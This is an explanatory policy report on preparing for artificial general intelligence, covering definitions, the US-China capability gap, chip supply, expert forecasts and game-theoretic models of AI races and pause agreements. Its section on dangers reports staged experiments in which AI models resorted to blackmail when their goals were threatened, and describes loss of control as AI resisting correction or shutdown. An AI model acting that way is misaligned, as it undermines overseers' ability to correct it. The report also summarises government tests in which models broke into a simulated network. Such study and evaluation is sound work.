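# International Cooperation and National Preparation for Artificial General Intelligence

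## What artificial general intelligence means and what governments must decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful intellectual work, such as writing software, drafting contracts and running a research programme. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Other states have less influence over when AGI arrives, but it will affect them too. All governments have to decide how fast they want it to arrive, under what conditions, and whether to agree on those conditions with their rivals.

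Superintelligence goes beyond artificial general intelligence and means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months. Compute is the industry's word for the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's stock of compute is equivalent to around 20 million H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia.

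### Has it arrived? That depends on the definition

The best-known definition is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report by the policy research institutes RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, defines it as systems "matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work". The definition at the head of this section is close to the report's.

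OpenAI's definition is worded similarly but sets a higher bar, because it requires systems to be autonomous and to outperform people rather than equal them. It also omits the word "cognitive", so it arguably covers most physical labour, as Negele and colleagues point out. OpenAI does not always use this definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that does not mention work.

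Suppose a company releases a system that can do all office work as well as human staff and more cheaply, but no robot can yet rewire a house or bathe a patient. AGI has arrived under the RAND Europe definition, but it may not have under OpenAI's charter. That depends on whether "most" work means most hours or most wages, which the charter leaves open, and on whether matching the staff is enough. If someone still has to check each piece of work before it goes out, the system also fails the charter's requirement of autonomy. Ministers who agree on all the facts about the system could therefore still disagree about whether AGI exists.

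Negele and colleagues sort the definitions in circulation by milestone, and suggest that AI might pass the milestones roughly in this order:

- AI matches people at AI research itself.
- AI matches people at the desk-bound parts of all science.
- AI matches people at all intellectual work.
- AI matches people at all work, physical work included.

The order of the milestones matters for policy because some dangers can arise before the last one. AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement, and a sudden lead for one country or a loss of control is easiest to imagine at that stage. Mass unemployment is mainly a risk at the later two milestones. A treaty or emergency plan that takes effect "when AGI arrives" could therefore start too late for one danger and too early for another. It would be safer to name the specific AI ability that triggers the treaty or plan.

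### What the strongest systems can do, and who builds them

As of December 2026, the strongest public systems come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These systems work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run code, use other software and correct their own mistakes over many steps.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study published in July by the British and American state bodies that test AI, includes a simulated company network that a model must break into and work through in 32 steps. The whole task would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The most capable American models, working alone, reached 28.5 steps on average. The network had no active defenders and its designers had built in a way through, so the result is weak evidence of how models would perform against a well-guarded bank. It does show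 AI carrying out a long piece of expert work from beginning to end.

AI's abilities remain uneven. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues described a "jagged frontier" in which AI was strongest where data is plentiful and success is easy to check, as in coding and formal mathematics, and weaker where work depends on unwritten know-how or handling objects. Several of the failures they listed are already out of date. The gap between desk work and physical work matters most here because definitions of artificial general intelligence differ on whether they include physical work.

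### How far China trails

The newest estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones is about three months. It comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which covers open-weight models, meaning those that anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, an American model, had reached the same score on a broad index of tests 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published its model on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release, so the estimate depends partly on when it is made.

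Older estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In April, CAISI (2026), the American testing body, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. But that same month, Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

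These figures disagree largely because they rest on different tests. In July Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. A week later UK AISI and CAISI published their results on hacking. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

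The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, probably because developers can train towards questions they can see. Three months is therefore a fair estimate for broad public measures, and six months or more for hacking and unfamiliar problems. None of these studies could include models that companies on either side have not released.

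If American developers are three months ahead, they can do about three months of extra testing before a Chinese rival catches up, provided the rival keeps up its pace. The rival might slow down, because part of Chinese progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relying on unnamed insiders, reported that American companies' defences against distillation had helped to delay the next flagship model of Z.ai, another Chinese developer. A leading company that holds back a model also prevents its rivals from distilling it.

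### Who controls the chips

Compute is where the American advantage is widest. The supply of advanced AI chips runs through a handful of firms:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips. The commercial data firm WireScreen (2026) gives that figure for 2025, and puts China's share at about 1 percent.
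- Nvidia designs most of the chips.
- Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

The United States hosts roughly 75 percent of AI computing capacity and Europe about 5 percent, according to the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent, measured by electrical power.

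The US government uses this position to limit which chips Chinese companies may buy. Since 19 November 2026, it has also required licences when overseas data centres offer them large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Chips also matter for an international agreement because large data centres, which depend on scarce hardware from very few suppliers, are harder to hide than copies of code.

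### The dangers

People who worry about AGI do not all worry about the same thing, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct them or shut them down. This could happen abruptly, with a system working against its operators, or slowly, as institutions hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back. Negele and colleagues cite experiments by Anthropic's researchers in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail when their goals were threatened. The situations were staged, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

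A person with bad intentions can misuse a capable AI system even if the system never escapes human control. The usual fears are biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. Its weights were about to become public, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The Decoder reported that UK AISI called the risk from open models "persistent and irreversible".

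The expectation of AGI could lead rivals to war even if the technology never works as hoped. A state that believes its rival is about to gain a lasting advantage may try to slow that rival with export controls or cyberattacks on data centres. In the extreme case, it may strike first while it still can. Negele and colleagues note, however, that preventive wars have been rare, as have weapons that suddenly overturned the military balance.

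AGI could also concentrate power inside a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and soldiers and officials can refuse to take part, whereas AI systems built to obey one leader would not. This argument is so far mostly theoretical. Power could also concentrate more slowly through the economy. If machines replace most labour, income shifts from workers to the owners of the chips and models, and workers lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

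That slower route begins with mass job loss, which is a danger in its own right and the one economists disagree about most. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 percent to output over ten years. Others whom Negele and colleagues cite expect growth of well over 10 percent a year. These forecasts are too far apart for a labour ministry to plan sensibly for both with one programme.

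### Four choices

A government can race to build AGI by funding its own developers, removing rules that slow them and denying rivals the means to catch up. It can restrain development at home through licences, mandatory tests or bans. It can try to agree limits with its rivals, the strictest being a pause, which would halt development of more capable AI while existing systems stay in use. Or it can prepare society by retraining workers, making infrastructure more resilient and building a civil service that understands the technology.

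Most governments will combine these options. Preparation is useful alongside any of the others. Restraint at home is easier to defend if rivals accept it too, since otherwise it may give them the lead. Racing and negotiating are harder to combine. Export controls, for example, may give a country something to bargain with, but they also give the other side a reason to doubt that its offer of limits is sincere. Which mixture looks best depends largely on the danger a government fears most. A government that fears a rival's lead has reason to move fast, while one that fears losing control has reason to slow everyone down, including its own companies.

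A race in this sense is competition in which each side moves faster or takes less care because it fears the other will reach AGI first. Both sides can act sensibly and still end up less safe. OpenAI's charter recognizes this problem and commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first. Governments have no court above them to enforce such a promise, so they would need other ways to make it credible.

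An agreement needs protection against defection, which means breaking it openly or in secret. Secret defection, through a covert project, is more troubling because the honest party keeps to the limits while the other pulls ahead. Verification lets each side check that the others are complying, but it faces political obstacles. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. It also judges that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it wished.

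### Why the evidence is mostly indirect

Unlike vaccines or interest rates, AGI has no record of outcomes for governments to study. No country is yet known to have acquired AGI by any definition that most experts would accept, no two rivals have lived under a treaty that limits it, and no government has managed the unemployment it might bring.

The people who know the technology best work for the companies that sell it. Regulators mostly depend on what developers report or volunteer, as Chatham House notes, and the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI safety institute over two years is less than the large private labs spend in a week. Officials therefore use forecasts in place of a known arrival date, mathematical models and the history of arms treaties in place of experience with AI agreements, and invented crises in place of real ones. Negele and colleagues read about 300 publications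 and concluded only that AGI between 2030 and 2040, or sooner, was plausible enough to plan for.

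## Forecasts and surveys of experts and the public

Estimates of when AGI will arrive come from surveys of researchers, forecasters with good track records, and models that extend recent trends. Most have moved earlier since 2023, and in November 2026 two forecasting groups brought theirs forward by a year or more. Comparing the estimates takes care because they refer to different milestones and the forecasters rely on much of the same evidence.

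### How far the dates have moved

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers put the chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. They put the chance that machines could take over every occupation at 50 percent by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded.

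A February 2026 survey asked 59 prominent people in AI safety when AI could do more than 90 percent of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. Their median answers were 2030 for a 25 percent chance and 2033 for a 50 percent chance. Part of the 14-year gap between 2033 and the 2047 median from Grace and colleagues reflects who was surveyed, not a change of mind. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers across the whole field, while the 59 belong to a community that formed around the worry that such AI is coming.

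In spring 2026, five forecasters at Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes, gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. One forecaster gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by October 2027, and another's range included "never". In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the group had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

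Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, pushed their forecast dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, which tracks changes in individual forecasts. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

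In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed its forecast dates but added a better method. The earlier method extended the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, but the forecasters didn't know what length would amount to full automation. The new method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers. If they work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how quickly this gain doubles and project when it will reach the level they expect of an automated coder.

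### The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic

The group's next revision, in November, was much larger, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

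Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

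The result depends on how the scores are analysed. Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR settled on a factor of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work.

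The evidence that AI caused the speed-up is weaker. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. The omission matters most for bottlenecks, because they determine whether the trend can continue. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check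 this finding.

Anthropic's public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. The report it published in August described a marked speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

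In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) urges the US Congress to subpoena the full, unredacted report.

### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate to forecast dates. They calculate that AI alone has now made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

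All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters put the chance of a second milestone, which amounts to superintelligence, arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

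Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the research speed-up that each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
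| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming software improvements alone can sustain a runaway acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use data from one company. The method based on staff reports also relies on a kind of survey for which well-calibrated answers are hard to get, as METR (2026) noted from its own past research in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The full model's result depends on runs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August, and it moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. However, at least three of the simple methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, so they may give dates that are too late.

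Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and were not sure why their earlier model had failed. Their forecast is a good reason to plan seriously for 2027, but it is weaker evidence for any particular month.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd found that his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

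The superforecasters were especially far off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns against superintelligence. AI reached the gold medal standard in July 2025.

Eighteen months of rapid progress makes anyone who predicted it look accurate, but older results are more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach specific achievements, such as winning at poker. They placed six too early and six too late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later data raised the figure to about 75 percent. However, METR's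 estimate implies that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

Vague predictions are hard to score. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the phrase precisely enough to test before putting the chance at around 6 percent. That estimate came before METR's measurement.

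### Who gets asked, and what they have read

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present AI techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that company leaders also have the best view of the next generation of systems, so a government cannot simply discount what they say. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputation by forecasting near-term current events, and that skill may not carry over to something unprecedented.

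The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly puts the same questions to AI researchers, economists, policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. Todd's scoring suggests that the panel's experts may have been too cautious, but their answers show that short timelines were a minority view among specialists a year ago.

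The panel has had trouble with wording too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. It at first reported these shares as if they were the probabilities of each outcome. The two can differ widely. For example, a candidate whom everyone expects to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

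Shared information is harder to correct for. Many forecasters shortened their timelines within days of METR publishing its redacted assessment. Because they were responding to the same document, their revisions are not independent evidence. If METR's figure turns out to be 1.3 rather than 2, most of them will have to lengthen their timelines again.

### Surveys about what governments should do

Surveys about policy cannot be scored this way, because no later event shows that a preference was right. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, ran one for *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. First, 55 AGI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia answered 22 questions about the main issues. Then 335 people from 65 countries rated 40 possible regulations and guidelines and five models of global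 governance.

The project uses Real-Time Delphi, in which a survey stays open for weeks and participants can revise their ratings as they see other people's arguments. This helps them notice considerations they had missed. It also makes their final answers less independent, so agreement at the end may partly reflect a few persuasive contributions.

The 335 respondents were futurists, diplomats and AGI experts, on average about five per country. Their ratings can help officials sort a long list of ideas, but officials cannot tell from them whether voters in any of the 65 countries would accept a treaty, or whether governments would sign one. The study has still had some diplomatic influence. Because of it, the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly asked the project's Jerome Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI, with members from China, Britain, Canada and five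 other countries.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might not slow development, since a company could still use the model internally.

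### Planning with a range of dates

Suppose a ministry starts setting up an inspectorate for data centres in January 2027 and opens it three years later, in 2030. A minister who has heard only the 2033 median from the February survey will think there are three years to spare. But the same respondents saw a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2030, so the inspectorate runs a substantial risk of opening too late. With the full range of forecasts, the minister can compare how long each measure takes with the chance that AGI comes first, and start the slow ones now. Measures that take weeks can wait for stronger evidence, provided someone has already drafted them.

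Planning for the whole range also keeps governments from preparing only for an early date. A government certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 might spend most of its budget on emergency measures and have little left for retraining programmes that would be useful in 2035. Ministers should get the range from several experts rather than one adviser, because Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

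Forecast dates can also change faster than governments can revise their plans, as the AI Futures Project's did between August and November. Governments could instead tie some decisions to observable signs, such as a leading developer's rate of progress doubling or AI completing major research projects without human help. They would then need regular access to the kind of internal data that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public.

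## Mathematical models of races and agreements

Game theorists study whether rival governments would keep to an agreement as the forecast date for AGI approached. They write down the choices open to each side and what each outcome is worth to it, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. These payoffs are nearly always invented, so the models are poor predictors of what Washington or Beijing will do. They are better at showing which assumptions lead to a race and which make restraint stable.

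### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a two-state model, each state chooses whether to race or restrain. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

If its rival restrains, a state gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to restrain do not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

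AI built in a hurry endangers the country that builds it as well as everyone else. If this danger lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, the game becomes an assurance game.

| A state's choice | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

In the assurance game, a state does best by matching its rival, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the rival to show restraint. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. The expected value of restraint is 3*p*, and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 50 percent. At 60 percent, a state expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it restrains. At 40 percent, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4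 from racing, so it races. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected value of racing is 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than that of restraint, so a state races however much it trusts its rival.

The 50 percent threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for restraining while the rival races is −2 instead of 0, each side must be 75 percent sure that the other will restrain before it does so itself.

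In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by detecting cheating early enough to deny the cheater its gain. In an assurance game, each side mainly has to convince the other that it will show restraint.

### Which game the rivals are in

Experts disagree about which game describes AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they reject that picture. They argue that racing adds to several risks, makes opponents more likely to race too, and may bring smaller benefits than supporters think. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American racing could destroy the trust that restraint requires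 in an assurance game.

The game may also change as the technology advances. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and suggests that the model may also fit the United States and China. While the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Those are assurance-game preferences, although a chief executive risks little by stating them.

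Even a very large danger may not stop states from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is, because the winner gains so much from being first. This result depends on whether one state's restraint makes the disaster less likely. If the rival would cause it anyway, a state that holds back suffers the same disaster and gives up its chance of winning.

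### How much safety racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully teams race, which a simple choice between racing and restraint leaves out. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the disaster is equally bad for everyone.

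A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, so when *e* = 1 the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team slightly reduces its safety, it is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to end in disaster. The teams settle on the level of safety where these two effects balance. With *n* teams, the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that figure is negative. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the probability to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

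Mergers, joint projects and trust-building therefore reduce the danger in this model. A high μ, which means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, also reduces it. Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

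Less intuitively, more information generally makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. At low enmity and low μ, however, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

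### When knowing the rival's position is dangerous

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which changes the result on information. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 10.

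Public information about capabilities makes states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals remain careful and public information makes the race safer on balance. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. The earlier warning about information therefore applies mainly to races where even a small lead is almost sure to win.

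Two cases from cold-war history illustrate the model. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. American officials could not check the claim, feared they were far behind, and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the two countries were close in space technology, and the Americans hurried to catch up. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations. The missile example also concerns how many weapons a state built, not how carefully it built them.

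Decisiveness is hard to measure for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and states can see how effort turns into progress. Frontier AI arguably fits, since more compute has improved it fairly predictably. American and Chinese models are also only months apart on public tests. If AI is a decisive race, published rankings that show the two countries close together give both a reason to take less care.

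*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three racing labs get through the period in which AI takes over its own development in 18 months. A common rule on how much compute goes into research would lengthen that period to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. States are unlikely to publish that freely. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a narrower bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact can hold depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

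How quickly rivals notice each other's decisions also matters. If the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see at once when a rival stops, neither goes past the point where further progress would be too risky even if the rival stood still, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. If they notice too slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or keep racing until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster detection can make things worse at this level of trust, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes better than stopping first, but detection helps again once it is fast enough. Stopping is permanent in this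 model, however, so neither firm can agree to stop and then restart in secret.

### A pause that becomes harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, a leader and a follower, to stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. Gan calculates how much time each would have to respond if the other secretly restarted development, and whether both would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this.

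The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, whether or not the countries are pausing. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research, so this growth alone doubles the speed of research every year. Capability ranges from 0, for an AI that automates the engineering work of AI development, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better AI also speeds up research, which is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0 for the same compute. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and going from 0.5 to 1 takes only the last three.

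The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up knowledge the leader developed. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, and at first it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up.

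This catch-up time is the leader's response window, how long it has to act after the follower starts to advance in secret. The window shrinks during a pause that both sides honour. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower's stock of compute grows, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. If inspectors need ten months to find a covert project, they would find one in time if it began when the pause did, but not if it began a year later.

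Gan combines this window with a game that has four payoffs for each country:

- If both countries pause, each gets 2.5.
- If one advances in secret and the other does not respond, the cheat gets 3.2.
- If both race, each gets 1.0.
- If a country keeps waiting while its rival advances, it gets 0.6.

This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs calculated from assumed values and probabilities. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

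Monitoring reduces the expected gain from cheating. If the honest country discovers a covert project in time, it restarts its own programme, because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The cheating country then also gets 1.0. If *q* is the chance of discovery within the window, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from cooperation once *q* reaches about 32 percent. The shorter the window, the more intensive inspections must be to keep *q* at that level.

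They also have to be affordable. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, this amount buys enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The actual window falls below that length at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24, but after paying for it each country would be left with 0.699, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

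Changes to the assumptions move the date a long way.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
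| The leader would win 55 percent of control in an open race | 10.8 |
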